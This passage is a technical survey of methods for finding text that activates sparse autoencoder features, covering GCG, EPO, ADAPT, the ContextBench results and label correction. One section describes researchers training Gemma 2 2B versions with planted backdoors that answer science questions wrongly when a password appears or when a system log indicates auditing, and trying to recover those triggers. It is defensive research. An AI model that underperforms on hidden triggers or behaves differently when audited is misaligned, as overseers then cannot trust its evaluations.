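The easiest method is to read the feature's maximum activating examples, which Neuronpedia lists for many SAEs. Without such a list, someone has to run the model over a large corpus. This takes about as much compute for thousands of features as for one, whereas optimising text to activate a feature requires a separate run for each one. Optimisation therefore makes most sense for a few features, or for directions that nobody has catalogued.

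A corpus contains only what people happened to write, so it may lack some of the text that activates a feature. Thompson and colleagues searched for text that activates a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to "for example" and "i.e.". They found that putting the two together activates it more strongly, and that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that corpus examples can also fit two explanations. If all the texts on some subject are in one language, the examples can't show whether the feature responds to the subject or the language.

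A language model can also write the text. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a feature's Neuronpedia label and top examples, and asked it to look for common themes and write one or two sentences that would activate the feature. The sentences are fluent, but whether they activate the feature depends on the label. One feature fired mostly on the number "1" but had a misleading label, and GPT-4o's sentences largely failed to activate it.

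A model that sees the scores for its text can correct such mistakes. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses a loop in which a model writes a sentence, receives a score computed from its own activations, and writes another. The study tests whether models have special access to their activations, so it must rule out the "trivial" explanation that the model just learns from the scores which sentences do well. A search for text that activates a feature doesn't need to rule this out, because it only needs sentences that score well.

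### Telling the model to think about a concept

A prompt can also make a model represent a concept while it writes about something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it, often in spikes on a few tokens.

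*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* extends this test to 25 open-weight models with between 4 billion and 744 billion parameters. The models copied 50 neutral sentences while following instructions about ten concepts, such as bread. To get a direction for bread, the researchers took the activation vector at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average vector for 99 unrelated words. They then measured the component along that direction while the model copied the sentence. The benchmark has six measures:

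| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engage | Whether "think about bread" raises the component | It does in nearly every model |
| Suppress | Whether "don't think about bread" pushes it below its level without any instruction | Almost never |
| Dial Rank | Whether it rises with a requested intensity from 1 to 4 | It does in most model families |
| Temporal Control | Whether it rises only in a requested part of the sentence | Varies widely; most reliable at the end |
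| Coverage | Whether it rises on every kind of word | Varies widely; strongest on punctuation and determiners |
| Layer Targeting | Whether it rises only at a requested layer | No model managed this |

The models' combined scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect control. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, scored highest.

The study didn't use SAE features, so it offers only indirect evidence about how to activate them. A larger component along a concept direction doesn't show that any feature has crossed its activation threshold. A narrow feature for the word "bread" would probably activate on that word in the instruction but not on the copied sentence about a bus. A reader also objected that the models might be representing the instruction, with bread as a side topic, rather than bread itself. If so, the prompt could activate a different feature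 from the intended one. Running an SAE on the copied sentence would show whether a given feature activates there.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, edits a text one token at a time and uses gradients to choose which edits to try. A language model begins by looking up each token's embedding in a table. A lookup has no gradient, but it gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplication does have a gradient. If $g_p$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $p$, then replacing token $a$ there with token $b$ should change the score by about

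$$f(t_{a \to b}) - f(t) \approx (E_b - E_a) \cdot g_p$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the two embeddings. For a 12-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, one backward pass through the model estimates the effect of all 600,000 possible swaps.

Each round of GCG has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current text.
2. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a batch of candidates, each with one randomly chosen swap from these lists.
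4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the best actual score.

The last step is necessary because the estimate is linear, which makes it inaccurate for a change as large as replacing a whole token. Cardoso and colleagues checked the estimates on 50 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. Among the tokens that GCG tried, those with more favorable estimates were hardly more likely to raise the activation, although they accounted for most of the large gains. The estimates also undervalued many useful punctuation and formatting tokens.

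GCG rewards nothing except activation, so its texts are usually gibberish that mixes languages, scripts and fragments of words.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Thompson and colleagues added a reward for fluency. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t), \qquad H(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. $H(t)$ is the text's cross-entropy, or the model's average surprise. The fluency weight $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. At $\lambda = 1$, an edit that raises the cross-entropy by 1 has to raise the activation by more than 1 to be worthwhile. The same $\lambda$ is therefore stricter for a feature whose activations peak at 5 than for one that reaches 100.

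No single weight $\lambda$ suits every feature, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight texts, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, EPO makes 32 variants of each text by GCG-style swaps, for a total of 256 candidates. It then picks the best candidate for each $\lambda$, and the same candidate can be chosen for more than one $\lambda$. GCG is the special case with a single text and $\lambda = 0$.

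The output is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. It consists of the texts for which the search found no alternative that was both more fluent and more strongly activating. The table shows four texts from the curve for a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, with their scores at three fluency weights:

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.93 | −1.10 | **−31.4** |
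| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | **−0.98** | −33.7 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.02 | 4.13 | 2.61 | −1.11 | −38.2 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | **3.85** | −2.76 | −68.9 |

The first and third texts differ by one swap, from "best" to "surprise". The swap raises the activation by 0.75 and the cross-entropy by 0.76, so it improves the total only if $\lambda$ is below $0.75/0.76 \approx 0.99$. The total rises from 0.59 to 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and falls from −4.46 to −5.23 at $\lambda = 2$.

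EPO's advantage over searching a corpus depends on how fluent the text has to be. For the "example" neuron, EPO's texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than corpus passages with a similar cross-entropy of about 4. Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO with a scan of 100 million tokens on 350 random directions in the residual stream. EPO found text with much higher activations when any text was allowed, but the scan did slightly better when EPO's texts had to have a cross-entropy below 6.

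Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to SAE features in GPT-2 small and the first Gemma 2B model. For a GPT-2 feature about legalisation, their first attempt produced a mostly readable text that activated the feature more strongly than anything in a 3-million-token corpus. Their version of EPO also samples replacement tokens from the model's predictions, so the search favors words that fit the preceding text.

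### Why single-token edits get stuck

A better text may be two edits away, with each edit harmful on its own. Thompson and colleagues give the case of an important word that consists of two tokens. Suppose a feature fires on "varroa", which the tokenizer splits into "var" and "roa", and the current text has "honey bee" in that place. With invented numbers and $\lambda = 1$:

| Words in the text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Total |
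|---|---|---|---|
| honey bee | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| var bee | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| honey roa | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| varroa | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Both single swaps make the total worse, so the search has no reason to take the first step toward "varroa".

The result of a search therefore depends heavily on luck. In 60 runs of EPO on the "example" neuron, each starting from a different random text, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst runs was 20% of the feature's highest activation in the corpus.

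EPO's own remedy is to restart every 30 rounds. It picks a random weight $\lambda$, keeps the best text for that weight and discards the other seven. The trade-off curve gets worse at first, but within ten rounds it is usually better than before the restart.

Graham and colleagues use other models to make larger changes to the text. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o EPO's current texts, ranked by activation. It asks for grammatical paraphrases of the best ones and for new sentences that test different guesses about what activates the feature. EPO then continues from the new texts. GPT-4o isn't given the feature's label, so a wrong label can't bias what it writes.

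Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations. It also freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the words on both sides, then rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens in a 36-token text. Both variants beat plain EPO on most features and add little to the running time.

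Inpainting should work best when the tokens on which a feature fires are also the ones that cause it to fire. A feature that fires on the full stop after a sarcastic sentence is harder, because freezing the full stop still lets the sarcastic words change. EPO-Assist doesn't have this weakness, because GPT-4o is given the whole text.

### ADAPT

Cardoso and colleagues put more effort into choosing the starting text. Their method, ADAPT, begins with a beam search, which needs no gradients. The search starts from single tokens, extends them with words to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts that activate the feature most. Since ADAPT scores the last token, a search that could only add words at the end might return "foo foo foo" for a feature that activates on "foo". ADAPT therefore also inserts words in the middle, which can improve the context before the key token.

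The second stage lasts 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT makes either GCG swaps or swaps sampled from the model's predictions, with equal probability. It divides its ten texts into three groups and guarantees each group two places, so one early success can't crowd out the others. The fluency penalty starts small and grows:

$$\lambda_r = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(r - r_{\text{mid}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the round, $r_{\text{mid}}$ is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum, and $s$ sets how abruptly the weight rises. ADAPT can also apply the penalty only to cross-entropy above a chosen limit, so that making an already fluent text more predictable does not improve its score.

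Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 Gemma Scope features, chosen to vary in density, vocabulary diversity and locality, from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6%, and BEAST, a pure beam search, on 84.0%. GCG did relatively well in early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which may explain why combining the two approaches works throughout the model.

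The comparison with EPO is less informative because it doesn't measure fluency, which much of EPO's search is meant to improve. EPO also ran with six texts for 50 rounds, whereas Thompson and colleagues used eight texts for 300 rounds. Cardoso and colleagues didn't test EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting, so it isn't known which method finds fluent text best.

Three people also rated how clearly the texts showed what each of 60 features responds to. ADAPT's texts scored significantly higher than GCG's, but 50 of the features came from a set weighted toward features that are difficult for GCG, which favours ADAPT. More generally, GCG's texts were easier to interpret when they activated the feature more strongly (correlation 0.645), even though they were gibberish.

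Cardoso and colleagues also searched for text that activates two features at once. Shabalin and colleagues had tried this with the legalisation feature and one for Wonder Woman. Their search, which gave very little weight to fluency, found a text that activated both features strongly, though neither reached its maximum. For comparison, they wrote a text by hand that ended in "Wonder-weed", but one feature activated on "Wonder-" and the other on "weed". Pairs of local features can be difficult because each may need its own token. ADAPT succeeded when one feature was local and the other responded to a wide context, such as a feature for "bit" and one for Marvel films.

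### Searching when the feature is inactive

Most searches start from a text on which the feature doesn't fire. If the feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, a random 12-token passage from the corpus has at most a 1.2% chance of activating it. When the activation is zero, its gradient is normally zero too, so every token swap has the same estimated effect on the feature and only fluency can guide the search.

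The usual solution is to score a value from before the activation function, such as $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row and $b_i$ its offset. In the toy model from the first section, the tourism feature has a value of 0.2 on "We met in San Francisco", below its threshold of 0.5. A swap that raises this value to 0.4 leaves the activation at zero but still improves the search's score.

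The papers differ in what they score, and some don't specify it:

- Shabalin and colleagues use the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's decoder direction, without the SAE's offset or scaling. One sentence in their post calls the score "post-ReLU", which would remove the signal. For pairs of features, they add a constant before the ReLU so that negative values still have a gradient.
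- Graham and colleagues write only that they maximise activation. But their normalised results for EPO go down to −1.04, and a JumpReLU feature can't have a negative activation, so they probably scored the value before the threshold.
- Cardoso and colleagues define the target as the activation itself and don't explain what guides the search while it is zero. Their beam search tries thousands of starting sequences, so it may often find one on which the feature already fires.
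- Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, run EPO on a weighted sum of several features' encoder rows. Their score is the component of the activation vector along that sum, with no threshold, so it always provides a signal.

Leaving out the offset doesn't change which text scores highest, because the offset is the same for every text. Using the decoder direction instead of the encoder row can lead the search to text that doesn't activate the feature. In the toy model, the bridge feature's encoder reads only $x_1$, but its decoder direction is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$. "We met in San Francisco" has the vector $(0, 2, 0.2)$, so it scores 1.2 along the decoder direction even though the bridge feature is inactive. A search could raise this score further by adding more about San Francisco without mentioning the bridge.

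Even the encoder's value can be unreliable far below the threshold, because SAE directions overlap and a small rise may come from an unrelated feature. It is therefore worth running the full SAE on the final text to check that the feature fires.

### Does cross-entropy measure fluency?

Cross-entropy measures how predictable a text is, and predictable text can be unnatural. Repetition is the clearest example. Suppose the first "quite" in a text has a surprise of 10, the second 5 and the next eight 0.1 each, because the model now predicts the repetition. The average is 1.58, far below the 3.7 that Thompson and colleagues measured for ordinary 12-token passages. A search for a "quite" feature can therefore improve both halves of its objective by repeating the word. Shabalin and colleagues got many repetitions of "quite" among their strongest results for such a feature, though they weren't very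 readable.

Graham and colleagues deal with this by counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing. The lower limit excludes heavy repetition, but the upper limit is high enough to admit the "selection poker" text above, which has a cross-entropy of 7.35. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, anything above about 6 is unusual for a 12-token passage. The two limits aren't strictly comparable, because the texts differ in length and the scores come from different language models.

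To check the measure, Graham and colleagues had five people rate the fluency of 80 texts from 0 to 5. The average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. But the texts came from a task where the methods rewrote a sentence in a short story, not from the searches for SAE features. The sample also mixed GPT-4o's sentences with EPO's much rougher ones. Part of the correlation may come from that obvious difference, so it is weaker evidence that cross-entropy can rank two similar texts or detect repetition.

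The choice of language model affects the measure too. Thompson and colleagues found that larger models led to more understandable texts. Shabalin and colleagues noticed that Gemma assigned high probability to odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu" at the very start of a text, so rewarding fluency put them there. They fixed this by putting Gemma's usual chat opening before the text.

Fluency also doesn't guarantee that a text will help anyone understand the feature. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, larger weights lowered the activations, and at $\lambda = 1$ the raters found the texts no easier to interpret. Saini and colleagues use cross-entropy to keep the search close to text that the model might have seen in training. They don't treat it as a measure of readability, because their most effective prompts were often fragmented or in several languages. A fluency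 penalty is therefore worth keeping when looking for what would activate a feature in real use, but a weaker one may be better for learning only what the feature detects.

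## Which features text activates most strongly

Some features are much easier to activate with text than others. Graham and colleagues built the ContextBench benchmark partly to test whether density, vocabulary diversity and locality explain the difference. Vocabulary diversity has the clearest effect. The evidence on density and locality is weaker than it looks, mainly because of how the benchmark scales its scores and which features it contains.

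### The 205 features

Graham and colleagues chose 205 features by hand, looking for interesting and varied ones, so the set is not a random sample. Of these, 102 come from Gemma Scope (layers 15 and above of Gemma 2 2B) and the rest from Llama Scope (layers 14 and above of Llama-3.1-8B). They graded each feature at one of three levels on each property and found at least two features for each of the 27 combinations. They included five of the 205 because those features' activation strengths form two separate peaks, which some researchers consider a sign of quality.

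| Level | Density, Gemma Scope | Density, Llama Scope | Example for diversity | Example for locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.1% | below 0.012% | the word "off" | question marks (local) |
| Medium | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.012% to 0.061% | pronouns | questions that start with "Why" (regional) |
| High | above 0.5% | above 0.061% | joyful moods | capitalised text (global) |

Only density has numerical cut-offs. Those for Llama Scope are about an eighth as high because its dictionary is eight times as large.

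The set excludes features with densities above 2% or below 0.001%, because results for features that are nearly always or nearly never active would be hard to interpret. A "high-density" Gemma feature here fires on between one token in 200 and one in 50. The dense features that Sun and colleagues studied fire on more than 10% of tokens, so none of them would qualify.

### How the methods compared

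EPO and its two variants started from three random passages per feature and ran for 150 rounds on texts of 36 tokens. Graham and colleagues scored each text by dividing its highest activation on any token by the highest activation in Neuronpedia's corpus examples, so a score of 1 means the text activated the feature as strongly as the best corpus example. They counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, their range for fluent text. The table shows results for the 102 Gemma features, the only ones they report in detail.

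| Source of the text | Average score (95% interval) | Beats corpus examples | Beats EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 (3.02–4.70) | 96.9% | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 (2.80–4.47) | 94.9% | 57.0% |
| EPO | 3.11 (2.51–3.85) | 95.9% | – |
| GCG | 2.11 (1.54–2.82) | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 (0.50–1.49) | – | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 (0.36–0.53) | 17.3% | 2.7% |

A gradient search nearly always finds text that activates a feature more strongly than any of the corpus examples. The ranking of the three EPO versions is much less certain. The 95% interval for EPO-Inpainting's win rate over plain EPO is 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist's is 47.4% to 66.3%, which includes 50%.

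GPT-4o wrote its sentences without feedback on their scores, whereas EPO tested every candidate on the feature. The fluency filter also removed more than half of GPT-4o's texts and left none for about a quarter of the features. When the removed texts are included, GPT-4o's average rises to 0.68, not far below the 0.80 for corpus examples.

Graham and colleagues also ran the searches with the average activation over the whole text as the target, but this worked worse. EPO beat the corpus examples on only 67% of features, and EPO-Inpainting beat them on half. Some scores were in the hundreds and others far below zero, probably because the score divides by averages that can be close to zero. The results on the three properties below therefore use the maximum activation.

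### The reported effect of each property

Vocabulary diversity had the largest effect. All three EPO versions scored higher on high-diversity features than on low-diversity ones. GCG's scores rose less, and GPT-4o and the corpus examples scored low on both.

The paper gives no reason for this, but one of several plausible reasons is that evidence can accumulate, since the vector at the highest-scoring token also reflects the text before it. A passage that activates a joyful-mood feature can contain "wedding", "laughing" and "champagne", and each word may raise the activation on a later one. For a feature that detects the word "off", one occurrence may already bring the activation close to its limit.

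The search may also be easier for broad features. Only a few tokens in the vocabulary are forms of "off", but thousands fit a joyful mood, so swapping one token for another is more likely to increase the activation of a feature for joy, and the search is less likely to get stuck.

The corpus may instead explain the difference. It probably contains "off" in almost every kind of sentence, so the recorded maximum for that feature is close to the highest possible value. It covers only a tiny part of the ways to combine joyful words, so other text has more room to exceed the recorded maximum for the joy feature.

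Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If the corpus is responsible, a larger one should shrink the advantage of broad features. If the search is responsible, a longer search should let narrow features catch up. If evidence accumulates across related words, deleting the earlier ones should lower the activation on the peak token.

For locality, every method scored much higher on regional features than on local ones. Scores rose only slightly from regional to global features, and EPO-Assist's fell. A similar explanation might apply, since a regional feature can depend on several tokens, while a local one depends mostly on one.

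Scores peaked at medium density. Graham and colleagues suspect that very dense features introduce noise. Two opposing effects could also produce a peak. The more often a feature fires, the closer its recorded maximum probably is to its limit, which lowers its score. In 10 million tokens, a feature with a density of 0.01% fires 1,000 times and one with 1% fires 100,000 times. Rare features have more room above their recorded maximum, but a search is less likely to start from a text that activates them.

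### How far to trust the differences between features

Dividing a feature's activation by its corpus maximum compares features only in relative terms. Suppose a text activates one feature at 8, against a corpus maximum of 2, and another at 75, against a corpus maximum of 50. The first scores 4 and the second 1.5, although the second exceeds its maximum by 25 and the first by only 6. A high score can therefore mean that the text activates the feature unusually strongly or that the corpus activated it unusually weakly.

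Some of the recorded maxima also seem wrong. No corpus example should score above 1, because the strongest one defines the maximum, yet the highest score for a corpus example is 35.38. Either Neuronpedia's maximum for that feature is far too low or the benchmark measures activation differently from Neuronpedia. A difference in measurement would also explain why some corpus examples have negative scores.

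An error in a feature's maximum changes every method's score on that feature by the same factor, so the same method still wins and the win rates don't change. But the error distorts comparisons between features, which the analysis of density, diversity and locality depends on.

The effect is visible in the results for locality. Corpus examples should score around 1 or below at every level, but Graham and colleagues report that every method's scores jumped from local to regional features, apparently including those of the corpus examples. The example that scored 35.38 belongs to one of only two regional features with high density and low diversity. The corpus examples for these two features average 11.18, which adds about 0.7 to the average for the 31 regional features. Without the two features, the average for corpus examples over all the Gemma features would fall from 0.85 to about 0.6.

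The properties also overlap. Of the 47 local Gemma features, 28 have low diversity, compared with 6 of the 31 regional ones. Local features might score lower simply because most of them respond to a single word. The paper lists how many features each of the 27 combinations contains and the average score of the method that did best on them. Merging the three density levels gives these averages, with the number of features in brackets:

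| Diversity | Local | Regional | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 (28) | 4.9 (6) | 3.5 (6) |
| Medium | 4.3 (13) | 3.3 (14) | 4.9 (6) |
| High | 7.2 (6) | 6.3 (11) | 2.7 (12) |

At medium and high diversity, regional features score no higher than local ones. At low diversity, they score higher only because of the two features with suspicious corpus scores. Without those two, the regional average is 1.8. The reported jump from local to regional features may therefore be mostly due to diversity.

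The effect of diversity is more robust. Scores rise steeply with diversity among local features, and also among regional features once the two suspicious ones are excluded (1.8, 3.3 and 6.3). They don't rise among global features, possibly because a feature for German text, for example, is already close to its limit on ordinary German, which is common in a corpus.

In the same data, the averages are 3.0, 4.1 and 3.9 for low, medium and high density. The medium average is highest mostly because of six high-diversity features, and it falls to 3.1 without them.

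These calculations are rough. Taking the best method in each combination inflates the averages, especially in small groups. Of the 27 combinations, 18 contain only two or three features. Some of the listed maxima are also higher than the same method's maximum for fluent text, so the breakdown probably includes texts outside the fluency range. Still, the calculations show how much the apparent effects of locality and density depend on a few features.

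The paper's significance tests don't show whether features at different levels of a property differ, such as local and regional features. Graham and colleagues ran separate tests at each level of each property. Nearly all the p-values are tiny, but each test only compares the methods with one another at a single level. A suitable test would fit one model to the scores of individual features, with all three properties included. It would also need the Llama features, for which the paper gives no separate results.

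*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides some independent evidence on density. For each feature, a language model read 15 passages that activated the feature and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. Across 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, the correlation between sensitivity and density was only −0.06.

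This result fits the view that density matters little, but sensitivity measures whether a feature fires at all, not how strongly. A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a peak in the middle of the range. Tian and colleagues discarded almost 80% of the features they sampled, dropping those too rare to supply 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the examples were cut to about 21 tokens. The second rule probably removed many features that depend on a long context.

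### Failed searches and unreachable activations

A low score may mean that the search missed a text that would have activated the feature strongly, or that no such text exists. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context length, so the number of possible texts is finite and every feature has a maximum activation that text can produce. The highest activation found in a search or corpus is only a lower bound on that maximum, and we can't tell from it how much higher the maximum is.

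For about 4% of features, a corpus example activated the feature more strongly than any text EPO found, so the search missed something. Graham and colleagues also tested EPO on versions of Gemma 2 2B that they had trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password. They searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. EPO recovered the password "flower" in 5.1% of cases. It never recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", although both are fluent and trigger wrong answers. As in the "varroa" example, finding half of the password does not raise the score.

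Another of their models gave wrong answers when a system log in the prompt indicated that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find such a prompt when it searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise the audit prompts from the model's activations, and used EPO to find prompts that maximised activation along the classifier's direction. These prompts were much closer to the real trigger and led to wrong answers nearly every time, which showed that the first search had failed because its target was poor. However, training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which wouldn't be available in a real search.

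Features that look dead are an extreme case. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, sampled 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that never fired in Neuronpedia's corpus. They looked up which output tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. They used these tokens to make 1,450 random sequences and had a language model write 150 sentences. In the residual stream, 62% of the features fired on at least one of these texts, compared with only 9% of those from the MLP sublayers inside each transformer block.

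In 73% of the successful cases, the beginning-of-text marker and one other token were enough to activate the feature. These two-token inputs prove that text can activate these features, which no corpus had shown, but they are so unlike ordinary text that the features might still never activate in practice. The features that never activated could be dead, or they could need something that 1,600 attempts didn't include.

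Researchers can prove that no text exists only for a much stricter goal. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, asked whether any prompt can give a model exactly the same activation vectors as steering does. They proved that almost surely none can. For a steered prompt and any rival prompt, let $\tilde{r}$ and $r'$ be the activation vectors at chosen tokens. Both depend on the model's weights $\Theta$, and the two states are equal only if

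$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r' - \tilde{r} \rVert^2 = 0$$

If the model uses sufficiently smooth functions, $g$ is an analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Constructing one set of weights for which $g$ is positive rules out the first case. Because there are finitely many rival prompts, the probability that any of them matches is still zero.

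Mishra and colleagues prove this for random steering vectors and for the common kind made by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. A specially designed vector can match a particular prompt at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next. The proofs don't specifically cover SAE decoder directions. Clamping also depends on the feature's current activation, which isn't analytic under JumpReLU because it jumps at the threshold. The conclusion probably still holds, because a finite number of texts can produce only isolated points in a continuous space.

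Exact equality is a very strict standard, though. The theorem applies even to a steering vector too small to change a single output, so it doesn't show that steered states are unusual in any way that matters. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work, but their experiments on three small models give some evidence about them. For each of two steering vectors, they took ten prompts and searched for text that gave the steered activations, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position at a time. This method recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt.

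Longer prompts didn't reproduce the steered activations either. When the researchers placed as many as 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new harmful request, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complied more often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. So text and steering can produce the same behaviour through different internal states.

Elicitation is far easier than matching a whole vector because only one number has to reach a target. In the toy model, new text and clamping both brought the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 4, although the two vectors were different. The theorem doesn't rule that out, and the ContextBench scores suggest that text can go well beyond the corpus maximum. EPO-Inpainting's average of 3.79 is within the range that Templeton and colleagues typically use for steering, which extends to ten times the maximum. The models and the recorded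 maxima differ, so this shows only that text may be able to reach values outside the corpus range.

Steering usually holds that value on every token, but the benchmark requires it on only one. Steering can also move the activation vector much further than a change of text does. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far the activation at one layer moves when correct examples of a task replace scrambled ones in the prompt. The vectors they used to steer the model toward the task were 77 times as long as the typical move in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When the vectors were only as long as the typical move, steering had almost no effect. These vectors came from attention head outputs, not an SAE, and the study covers only one task per model, but the result is another reason to doubt that successful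 steering recreates the state that text would produce.

### Correcting labels with elicited text

The ContextBench searches also found features with misleading labels or examples. One feature's maximum activating examples suggested that it fires mainly on recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. The corpus examples probably just happened to mention current celebrities. Recent celebrities do activate the feature, but the old label was too narrow, and "famous people" would be a better one.

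EPO didn't use the labels, so it also found text that strongly activated the feature for the number "1", whose label had misled GPT-4o. Based on this text, the old label can be replaced with a much narrower one.

An elicited text only suggests a new label, because it usually contains several things that could activate the feature. It also shows what activates the feature most strongly, which may differ from what ordinarily activates it. To test the label for the "1" feature, a researcher could put "1" into dates, prices and lists, then replace it with "2" or "one". If only the sentences with "1" activate the feature, the new label is probably right. Graham and colleagues suggest automating such corrections but didn't test the idea.

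Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a language-model agent that does something similar. It writes texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, along with near misses that should not, and revises the label when the results disagree. Let $A$ be the share of the first group that activates the feature and $B$ the share of near misses that don't. The label's score is

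$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

A label that is too broad tends to lower $A$, because it covers text that does not activate the feature, while one that is too narrow tends to lower $B$. When the agent started from Neuronpedia's examples, revision raised the average score on 100 Gemma Scope features from 82.1% to 91.4%.

The agent can also start without a corpus by placing every token in the vocabulary after the start-of-text marker and recording which ones activate the feature. When it started this way, the score rose from 72.7% to 88.5%. In at least one case, the scan found activating tokens that were missing from the corpus examples. It suits features that respond to single tokens, and the agent can add context when a token alone isn't enough. The final scores are somewhat inflated because the agent makes up to ten revisions and keeps the best.

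A feature can fail the test even when its label is right. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, but 82 of them fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. To check whether the texts were a poor fit, they showed people 62 that had not activated features with high interpretability scores. People rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature. These features therefore seem to miss text that fits their concept, as happens in absorption. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, where Chanin and colleagues found more absorption.

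One way to find the cause is to generate one set of texts from the label and another from the examples alone. If the feature activates on the second set but not on the first, the label is probably wrong. If it activates on neither, the label may be accurate and the feature unreliable. The method of Tian and colleagues provides the second set, because they left the labels out after early trials in which including them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

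## Features that detect input and features that change output

Even an accurate label describes only the text that activates a feature. Many people who steer models infer more from it: if a feature fires on text about X, forcing it on should make the model write about X. This worked for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it depends on four assumptions:

1. The feature responds to X. A feature labelled "careful reasoning" may actually respond to the word "wait".
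2. The decoder writes what the encoder detects. Most SAEs let the two diverge during training, so a feature can respond to one thing and promote another.
3. Later layers turn what the decoder writes into text about X. They may instead treat it as information about the current word, so that a feature for "primary" leads the model to write "school".
4. The effect is the same in every context. A feature that helps a model copy words might promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

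Liu and colleagues tested how often a feature promotes the same concept that activates it. Their agent described the text that activates a feature, then amplified the feature in such text and described the tokens that became more likely. For 215 of 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, both descriptions met the study's standards. The two descriptions expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of these 215 features. One such feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related. One of these features responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. For the remaining 7%, the researchers could not establish a connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

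The total of 70.7% without a match overstates how unreliable the usual inference is. Someone who wants text about tourism would probably be happy with Malibu, but other shifts would cause trouble. For example, one feature responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting".

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues proposed two scores to separate features that detect input from features that change output. Both scores use the list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature's decoder direction.

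For the input score, they took 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the collection of these peak tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

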